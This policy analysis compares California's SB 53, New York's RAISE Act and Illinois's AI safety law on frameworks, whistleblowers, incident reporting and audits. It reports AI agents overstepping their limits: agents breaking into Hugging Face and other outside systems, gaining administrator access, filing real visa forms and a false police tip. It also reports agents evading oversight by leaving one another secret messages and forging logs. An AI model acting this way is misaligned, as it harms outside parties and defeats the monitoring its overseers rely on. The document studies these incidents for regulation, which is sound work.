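SB 53 doesn't forbid this, because the company set the threshold at nine and the model stayed below it. But the company must publish a summary of the test and its result, and disclose whether outsiders were involved. It could not announce that the model had shown no dangerous abilities, because that would be a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Customers, journalists and legislators could then see how weak the framework was and press the company to improve it.

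SB 53 sets some minimum by defining a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document with no tests or safeguards would probably not qualify. The Attorney General could then sue the company for failing to publish a compliant framework. Courts would have to decide how much a framework must contain.

Suppose another developer's framework requires six weeks of testing by outside experts before any release. On 1 March a competitor launches a better model. The developer deletes the requirement on 2 March, releases its own model on 3 March without the tests, and publishes the revised framework on 1 April, just within the 30-day deadline.

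The company could not hide the change. Its transparency report, due on 3 March, would have to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, and the company could not claim to have followed the old framework. It would have to justify the change by 1 April, but the law does not require a good justification, and nobody has to approve the change.

Whether the release was legal depends on when the change took effect. If the published framework binds the company until it publishes another, the release broke the law, because the version on its website still required the tests. If the company can change its framework immediately and then has 30 days to disclose the change, the release was legal. The law's text could support either reading. Even the stricter one offers little protection, because the company could post the revised framework on its website an hour before the release.

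This loophole matters most if powerful AI comes soon, because companies will be most tempted to weaken their frameworks when they are racing to release a powerful model. A legislature could close it by requiring a company to publish any weaker framework 30 days before using it to justify a release. Someone who expects powerful AI to come late might resist even that, since today's frameworks will contain mistakes that companies need to be able to correct.

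### Whistleblowers

Published documents contain only what a company chooses to write down, so SB 53 also protects employees who know more. A frontier developer of any size may not silence or punish a covered employee for reporting concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The list does not include journalists. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law.

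Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for employee reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except anyone accused in them.

In a lawsuit, once an employee shows that reporting a problem probably contributed to their firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Courts can award attorney's fees and order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues.

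The main limit of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models without those duties has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of law. That protection may not apply if the engineer sees something dangerous that breaks no rule, which is a real possibility because SB 53 prohibits so little.

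Whistleblower protection is among the easiest parts of the law to support, whether powerful AI comes soon or late. It costs a company almost nothing until someone has a complaint, and it works immediately, without a new agency or technical standard.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York and Illinois copied most of California's SB 53. All three laws have essentially the same definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and catastrophic risk, as well as essentially the same ten framework topics and 30-day rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a shared "core regulatory template", while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions fit, because the states supervise companies differently despite the shared definitions.

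| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Fees to pay for oversight | None | Yes | Yes |
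| Power to add reporting duties | No | Yes | No |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's final RAISE Act, published by the State Senate as *S. 8828*, requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. That phrase, which is not in California's version, could help the Attorney General challenge a vague framework. The act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, which should include almost any model available online. It exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state.

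A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, administers the state's law. Developers need the office's agreement for any alternative schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas in California they set their own. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the office's costs. The statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts. The penalty for failing to file can reach $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is a small sum for any company that has to file.

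This requirement resembles licensing in that a company cannot legally operate without completing a government form. But the act contains no safety test and gives the office no express power to reject a complete statement, so a company meets the requirement by filing and paying, however dangerous its model.

The more important difference is that the office may write regulations to implement the act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as information about the aftermath of an incident or copies of companies' frameworks. California's legislature would need to pass a new law to do the same. Rulemaking can be faster than legislation, which helps if AI advances quickly, and the office can leave the power unused if progress is slow. Developers face some uncertainty about what the office will require.

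The power seems to cover information only. Governor Hochul has suggested that the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). That would be a safety standard, which the act's wording does not seem to authorize, so she would probably need another bill.

The office hired its first full-time employee only in September 2026. It opened registration on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, with hiring still under way (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). Large developers must register by 1 January 2027.

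Illinois requires registration from the same date, but its main innovation is an annual audit. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor to check whether it has complied with the framework and transparency requirements. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the company can require auditors to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

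The audit fills a gap in the other two laws. According to the law firm Akerman, California and New York have no clear mechanism yet for verifying that a developer follows its own framework. If a company skipped a promised test and nobody inside reported it, an auditor would have a good chance of finding out. But the audit only checks whether a company follows its framework, so the company that set its danger line at nine attempts out of ten could still receive a clean report.

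Audits cost more than publication, but the expense is easier to justify if auditors have years to learn the work. If powerful AI comes soon, Illinois's audits may start too late. On Kokotajlo's forecast, AI research will probably be fully automated before the first one.

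## Incident reporting: which failures must be reported, to whom and how fast

Illinois's audits will not start until 2028, but a duty to report failures can be useful from the day it takes effect. An incident report is a developer's notice to the authorities that something has gone wrong with a model. A developer with no failures has nothing to report, so the duty is a small burden if powerful AI comes late. If it comes soon, officials may learn of a dangerous failure in time to act.

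Companies must file incident reports only after certain events, whereas they must publish frameworks whether or not anything has happened. The duty to report is also separate from liability for harm. A developer could owe a report without having done anything wrong, and a state could sue over an event that the developer never had to report. State officials said that OpenAI did not have to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but in November California's Attorney General sued the company over it. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law, and accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight.

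### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident has four limbs, and an event qualifies if it meets any one of them:

- Weight theft: somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- Catastrophe: a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control: a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
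- Deception: a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behavior do not count.

SB 53 does not require a company to report the theft of a model's weights until someone is hurt, even if a foreign government stole the world's most capable model. By then the thieves might have been running the model without safeguards for months. The act's whistleblower provisions have a wider definition, under which weight theft also counts as an incident if it only damages property. An employee who manages the risk of such a theft can therefore qualify for whistleblower protection, although the company need not report the theft.

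The catastrophe category uses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which has thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. It is unclear whether the harm must pass one of these thresholds before a report is due, or whether a smaller harm is enough if it came from a failure that could have caused a catastrophe. On either reading, a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

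Deception is the only reportable category that requires no harm, so it offers the earliest warning. But the developer judges whether the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and could decide that it does not. The exemption for tests is sensible, because companies might run fewer tests for deception if they had to report every one that found it.

An earlier version of SB 53 covered more incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that late amendments, made in response to opponents' concerns, had narrowed some categories to events that "actually result in harm". The narrower wording fits poorly with the Legislature's stated purpose of keeping the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks".

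### Deadlines and confidentiality

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. The report includes the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Developers can amend the report later but do not have to explain the cause. Only large developers can be fined for failing to report.

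If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This deadline does not cover some dangerous events that have not yet hurt anyone. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and enters a hospital's network, where it could switch off ventilators at any moment. Unless the agent deceived its developer, this is not a critical safety incident under SB 53 until the agent hurts somebody, so the developer does not have to give the 24-hour warning.

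New York allows 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that New York's original bill could have covered events that had not yet caused harm. Amendments in March 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53. Illinois also requires incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Neither New York's law nor Illinois's helped in the summer of 2026, when New York's had not taken effect and Illinois's was brand new.

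Shorter deadlines are more valuable if AI advances quickly. But California's 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company gets more time to report if it monitors its agents badly.

Developers and members of the public can file reports through a confidential portal (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* gives the link). Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. A company attacked by another firm's AI could presumably use the portal too.

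The Legislature exempted these reports from public records requests because they might contain information that threatens public safety or compromises the response to an incident. The office or the Attorney General may share them with legislators, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. CalMatters (2025) reported that these recipients may get versions with trade secrets removed.

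From 2027 the office must send the Legislature and governor an annual summary that combines information about the incidents it has reviewed and leaves out the companies' names. This will be hard to do well because there are so few frontier developers. Readers may guess the company if the summary describes an incident in any detail, but they would learn very little from a bare count.

### The incidents of 2026

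OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, around 1,200 agents found a message board where they could coordinate, and 700 of them joined the attack. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the Attorney General's complaint.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes similar cases that soon came to light at other firms. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

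The incidents that Anthropic reported in October mostly involved live websites. In one, a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form could not load it, so it went to the real form on a State Department website. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications there, none of which the department processed, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

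### Whether SB 53 required reports

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local found that SB 53 also did not cover the Anthropic and Meta break-ins or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

SB 53's weight-theft and loss-of-control categories require a death or injury, and none of these events is known to have caused one. The loss-of-control category therefore doesn't cover the Hugging Face attack, although the Attorney General calls it a "loss of control" in the complaint.

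The catastrophe limb comes closer to covering the Hugging Face attack. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful supervision and evaded their developer's control, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes both kinds of conduct. But public accounts do not describe anything near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. On the looser reading, the damage to Hugging Face could have been enough, though Snow's conclusion suggests that the state reads the limb more strictly.

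The deception limb gives the best argument that OpenAI should have reported the attack. METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The forgery looks like deception meant to defeat the developer's monitoring. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive OpenAI, so the exemption for tests designed to elicit deception should not apply. OpenAI could still argue that the forgery did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. METR published its findings in late August, after Snow had spoken, but the office was still defending the threshold in September, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

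Anthropic's cases are easier to classify. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company says it found no attempt at concealment in the four break-ins, so the deception limb would not cover them. It seems not to cover the visa applications or the police tip either, because sending a form to the wrong website does not in itself deceive the developer.

The Philadelphia case also shows how an injury requirement can make reporting depend on luck. If the false tip had named an innocent man, and the police had believed it and injured him during an arrest, the loss-of-control limb might have required a report, even though the model would have done the same thing. Even then, SB 53 would have applied only if Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. The law encourages but does not require reports for models below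 that threshold.

Requiring reports only when someone is injured works better for familiar technologies, where regulators can learn from many small accidents before a large one. For someone who expects powerful AI soon, the first death may be too late to start learning. Someone who doubts the danger should also want reports of harmless failures, because a long record of them without injuries would support those doubts.

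### How the incidents became public

According to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of these incidents from AI companies, the firms their agents had breached, independent researchers and government testers. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but California, where the company is based, did not require a report.

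OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened. But Mission Local reports that the company had detected irregular activity as early as May. METR and the research group Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They agreed not to investigate whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. The German incident became public when Reuters reported it in early September, more than three months after it happened.

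The false police tip took about two months to reach the Philadelphia police, who called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". California's 15-day and New York's 72-hour reporting deadlines might not have helped, because they start only once an incident is discovered, and Anthropic first had to notice the tip. The tip was also not a critical safety incident.

Without a mandatory report to work from, officials had to request information from OpenAI. Members of Congress demanded records, with little success. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General) describes a similar effort by 15 states. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state's lawsuit accuses the company of stonewalling California's investigation. A short report would have shown officials what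 to ask about, though it would not have answered all their questions.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He had an interest in saying this, since he wrote the bill and was running for Congress at the time. But the vetoed bill did include annual audits, which might have found weaknesses in the tests before the agents did.

### Proposals to widen reporting

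In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called for AI developers to be required to notify organizations that their models break into (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open*). A developer would have to give "prompt written notice" if, during development or evaluation, its model got around another organization's security without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed that organization's protected systems or confidential information.

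That would cover the Hugging Face attack, and probably the other break-ins, without requiring an injury. But it would not have warned Hugging Face, which discovered the attack before OpenAI did. It would not cover the visa applications or the police tip, because the models used public forms and did not break through any security. The notice also would not go to the state, so officials might never see a pattern across several companies. Lehane also supports federal reporting of other serious incidents, but OpenAI was still working out which ones.

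GovAI proposes extending reporting to near misses, meaning failures that could have caused serious harm but did not, including those during training, evaluation and internal use. California's definition already covers internal use and exempts certain tests only in its provision on deception, so adding near misses would expand it more than explicitly covering those stages would.

GovAI also recommends independent investigations of serious cases. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) argues that the state laws require reports but do not set out what investigation follows or what evidence a company must keep. If a company deleted its logs after filing a brief report, investigators might never learn why an agent had escaped. GovAI's proposal would specify which data developers must preserve and make it easier to trace an agent to its operator. It would also require companies to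 plan how to fix the failure, with someone checking that they do, and share the lessons with the industry.

Matias and Zhang would extend reporting beyond frontier models. They cite June 2026 research by a University of Toronto team showing that freely available models running on local computers could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Newsom's argument that small models can be dangerous applies here. But the developer of a downloadable model may not know what people do with it, so reports would probably have to come from victims and researchers.

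The federal government has so far acted without a statute. After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and asked a senior defense official to design a reporting process. Hoefer notes that the federal guidance published soon afterward was voluntary. If the federal government adopts reporting standards at least roughly as strict as SB 53's, California may let developers follow the federal standards instead, even if the state never receives the reports.

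California also responded. Governor Newsom ordered agencies to prepare new safety plans in September (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)), and his office announced its next steps on mandatory standards in November (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)).

### The costs of a wider definition

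A definition that covers every unexpected action by an AI agent would produce more reports than anyone could read. Suppose a company's agents perform ten million tasks a month and work around a restriction in one task out of 10,000. The company would have to file 1,000 reports a month, most of them about trivial incidents, such as an agent opening a file it should have left alone. A serious case could easily go unread. The extra paperwork would also weaken the claim that reporting costs almost nothing if powerful AI comes late.

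A broad reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If finding an incident creates a legal obligation and a possible lawsuit, a company with poor monitoring may be better off than a careful one. GovAI suggests trying safe harbors, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. A company could use a quick report to escape responsibility for recklessness, so the protection would have to be limited.

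How officials sort incident reports will matter as much as how many they receive. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treat the sorting method as a choice California still has to make. They expect incidents to become more frequent and consequential as models improve, and want the state to make sure it receives enough information about the serious ones.

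One workable rule would require developers to report promptly each time a model enters an outside system without permission, forges its logs or escapes its test environment, and to report minor violations as quarterly totals. Large developers already send California quarterly summaries of their internal risk assessments, so they could send the totals through the same channel. Under this rule, the Hugging Face incident would have been reported within days of its discovery, while the case of the agent that opened the wrong file would have been counted in a quarterly total. People would still disagree about how to classify some incidents, especially ones like the visa applications, where the model caused no damage but acted on a real government system.

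## What the first year of disclosure showed, and who can check it

SB 53's disclosure duties took effect on 1 January 2026. Their value to people who disagree about when powerful AI will arrive is the evidence they produce. If nobody ever revises a forecast or a rule because of a published framework, the law has achieved little. Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe the purpose similarly in their Carnegie report, where the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, then verifies what they claim. In the first eleven months, the state relied on companies' claims more than it verified them.

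### What companies published

The public record of that period is thin. California does not require developers to register, so it has no official list of which companies must publish a framework and which have done so. The Cal OES page that links to the reporting portal gives no figures for incident reports or internal-use summaries. Some of the law's provisions begin only in 2027, as the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) notes, and the annual summary of incidents is one of them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many critical safety incidents companies reported in 2026, and the definition is narrow enough that the number could be zero.

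OpenAI has the fullest public record. In May it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI committed to placing each new model in one of three tiers for each of these risks, with safeguards that depend on the tier. The commitment is fairly specific, and it covers harmful manipulation, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include.

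The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of several violations of SB 53. Its first accusation, in February, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and whether an older OpenAI policy, the Preparedness Framework, required extra safeguards for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI said the policy required them only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do. According to Fortune (2026), the company conceded that the policy's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

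A company can therefore weaken a promise by reinterpreting it, without formally changing the framework. SB 53 requires companies to publicly justify material changes, but not new interpretations of existing text. Singer and colleagues list how detailed frameworks should be and which companies the policies should cover among the choices California still has to make.

The September accusation is more serious. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for any of the three major models it released after May, including GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counts at least three breaches in 2026. OpenAI did evaluate the models under its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, meaning that it can carry out advanced attacks on its own. That is important for the public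 to know, but the framework does not assess loss of control, the risk that the summer's incidents had made most urgent.

OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complied, and that the new framework explains how its existing practices meet regulatory requirements. If it assigned the tiers privately, it may have followed the framework but left a required summary out of its transparency reports. If it never assigned them, it probably broke the framework. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without seeing internal records. A court could impose at most $3 million for three violations.

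### What the Attorney General did

The Attorney General has concentrated on the Hugging Face attack. His office opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, while monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). It sued OpenAI in mid-November (ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026)). No fine under SB 53 is on public record.

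SB 53 could still matter to the lawsuit, because California's unfair-competition law lets the state sue over business practices that break other laws. In the complaint, the Attorney General accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies. SB 53 prohibits that failure if the policies are part of the company's published framework.

The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number no company document had made public. In one case, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Under SB 53's narrow definition, the company may not have had to report any of these events. The state learned the number through an investigation, and says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

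Even that number is hard to interpret. If OpenAI ran a million tests, 80 losses of control would be a rate of one in 12,500, but if it ran 8,000, the rate would be one in 100. A rise from one quarter to the next could mean that the models had become harder to control or that OpenAI had started looking more carefully. A useful disclosure would include the number of tests and the method of detection.

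### Whether insiders can fill the gaps

Employees could supply some of the missing facts, but legislators narrowed SB 53's whistleblower protection shortly before passing the bill. The San Francisco Public Press compared the drafts and found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed protection for contractors, board members and most employees. Newsom's working group had recommended covering employees, contractors and third parties. Federal whistleblower laws in the aviation, car and rail industries protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his staff would not say who had asked for them.

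Suppose an AI company's framework promises tests for biological-weapons risks. The company hires a contractor to run them, a manager stops them halfway, and the company reports that it completed them. The contractor has seen a clear breach of SB 53, but the law's whistleblower section does not protect contractors. California's general whistleblower law is also written for employees, so it might not help either.

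SB 53 protects someone who has reasonable cause to believe there is a danger of catastrophe, and it doesn't require proof that the catastrophe will happen. The newspaper therefore overstates its criticism when it describes the law as giving no protection before harm occurs, except to someone who correctly predicts a catastrophe.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said the narrower wording was meant to balance public safety against companies' fear that broad protection would expose trade secrets. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, calls the existing protection relatively good and gives further changes low priority. That is reasonable for the employees SB 53 covers, but the newspaper notes that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, so the law leaves out many of the people who might see a test go wrong.

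### Whether companies' own reports understate the risk

Moses argues that developers' risk reports consistently underestimate threats and omit important information, such as agents that have escaped control. The usual reply is that SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to lie about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework. However, WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) describes an exemption for good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

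This reply works against a company that claims to have run a test it skipped. It does little against a company that tested a model for two days and truthfully reported finding nothing, even if two months of testing would have revealed a dangerous ability. It also doesn't help if the company is wrong about its own systems. The Attorney General says OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, and that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. OpenAI could argue that it spoke in good faith if it missed the signs, but that defense would be much weaker if it ignored them.

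The penalty for false statements also depends on somebody discovering them, so it discourages dishonesty but is a poor substitute for checking. A developer's staff have the test results, logs and unredacted documents, while outsiders have only the published version.

### SB 813 and AB 1405

California took its first steps towards outside checking on 9 September 2026, when SB 813 became law (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026)). It lets the state certify independent verification organizations to assess AI models for safety. Companies could already hire outside testers, as CIO Dive notes, but the law adds an official credential and a possible legal benefit. If somebody later sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability, in Moses's summary.

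SB 813 does not require developers to undergo audits. A careful company has a reason to volunteer, because a good audit would help it in court, but a company that expects a bad result can decline. A refusal would mean very little if only one or two large developers volunteered, but if most did, it would look suspicious, and customers or insurers might press the company to explain it.

AB 1405, signed on the same day, creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence and reporting, but it does not require audits of developers either. A 2025 analysis of the bill by the California Senate Judiciary Committee defined a "covered audit" as one that a state statute requires. If the enacted version kept that definition, the registry's rules might apply to the child-safety audits of companion chatbots that another new California law requires, but not to a voluntary audit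 of a frontier developer.

These laws will take time to have any effect. The state must set its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and certify the organizations by January 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) and Moses. AB 1405's registry starts in 2029. On 18 September, after revelations of agents defeating AI companies' security protocols, Newsom ordered agencies to speed up both laws and consider mandatory verification (Governor of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). Two months later he published recommendations that would replace the rules companies set for themselves with state standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The recommendations would need new legislation.

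A mandate might not work immediately. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticizes an OpenAI policy blueprint for relying on things that do not yet exist, including a body of certified assessors and metrics for loss of control and recursive self-improvement. The paper expects these to take years to build, which would be too slow if Kokotajlo is right.

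### Evaluators inside the companies

The two leading American developers have meanwhile voluntarily given outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

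OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Limits on scope can exclude important subjects. The limits on METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack kept it from examining OpenAI's safeguards, one of the main things the public needed to know about.

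These evaluators can check facts that no published framework contains, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised and how its staff use unreleased models. They also began work more than a year before California is due to certify its first verifier. But the comparison with bank examiners overstates their authority, because a bank examiner works for the government and has legal powers, while METR has the access Anthropic agreed to give it.

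Funding and job moves also make independence harder to achieve. The Next Web reports that METR's inquiry into the July attack used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as the attackers. Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since changed employers. Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's working group, now works at Anthropic, and Ball, an adviser on the report, is at OpenAI. Another contributor joined the Office of Emergency Services, which badly needs the expertise. None of this proves bias, but the field is so small that the state will struggle to find verifiers with no ties to the companies.

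### What disclosure could settle about timelines

Disclosure is best at establishing facts about the present. A verified report could show whether a model can help a novice make a weapon, how often agents escape their test environments, or how much of a company's research its AI systems now do. METR's finding about the pace of Anthropic's work, which Patel cited in support of his shorter forecast, is evidence of this kind. But METR relied on access that Anthropic granted voluntarily, and SB 53 would not have required the company to publish the finding.

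Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether AI can keep finding more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of chips. Suppose each large developer reported every quarter how many chips its researchers used for experiments and how much computing it needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability. If the number of chips stayed constant while the time it took to halve the computing needed fell from twelve months to eight and then to five, Erdil would have good reason to raise his estimate of 10 to 20 percent. If AI systems took over most of the research and the halving time stayed at twelve months, Kokotajlo would have good reason to lower his.

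SB 53 does not require either number, because its internal-use summaries cover catastrophic risk rather than the speed of research. The Governor's November recommendations include transparency about automated AI research, which might fill this gap. Even with both numbers, it would be hard to separate the effect of better AI from the effect of more computing, because companies keep buying more chips. Companies would probably treat both numbers as trade secrets, and verifiers would have to see the raw figures.

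No developer's report can settle other parts of the dispute. A trend that holds through 2027 could stop in 2028, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave differently after the test. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends less on what models can do than on how quickly hospitals, courts and businesses change the way they work. They could accept every number in a verified report from OpenAI and still expect the transformation to take decades.

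## Where the AI companies stood on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and why

The companies that now have to produce this evidence argued for much of 2025 over how much of it a state should be able to demand. Some endorsed the bills, some paid for campaigns to stop them, and several became more favorable to a bill only when it was about to become law or already had.

### SB 53

In June 2025, before SB 53 contained any disclosure duties, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a national transparency standard. He suggested that states pass narrow transparency laws that the national standard could later replace, according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*.

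OpenAI wanted California to defer to other authorities. In a letter dated 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. A company that let federal officials test its models for national security risks might then have satisfied California without publishing a framework. The letter did not name SB 53, though Wiener had added the bill's disclosure duties a month earlier. Lehane also warned against an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, which builders often blame for delaying construction.

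Legislators narrowed SB 53 in early September to address opponents' concerns. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis does not identify who asked for each change, but The American Prospect reports that OpenAI and other large technology firms had input.

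Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last amendments. It preferred federal rules but argued that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also feared that, without a law, competition would push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. Anthropic acknowledged that the bill would formalize what it and several rivals already did. It wanted regulators to have the power to update the rules.

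The committee's register of positions lists Anthropic and the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organization, as supporters. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz do not appear under their own names. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless legislators amended it further. They wanted 60 days to correct violations and objected to million-dollar fines for paperwork errors. They also cited DeepSeek in arguing that the law should cover risky models from companies of any size, a change that would have extended the burden to smaller firms.

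Companies can oppose a bill through a trade group without signing a letter themselves. But a member can disagree with its association, so the letter does not show what Google or Microsoft thought. Both stayed silent, and each may have mildly supported the bill, mildly opposed it or decided it was not worth a public fight.

After Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a path toward harmonization with the federal government. Matsui (2025), a Democratic member of Congress from California, quoted that statement and cited Meta as also approving of the law's direction. The law gave OpenAI much less than it had asked for in August, because it lets officials accept equivalent federal standards only for incident reports.

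### How the RAISE Act came to resemble SB 53

Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member, wrote the RAISE Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Bores told Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that he sent leading AI companies two drafts before introducing the bill, and that some responded in detail. He said that Californian venture capital groups declined to suggest edits and later spent money trying to kill the bill.

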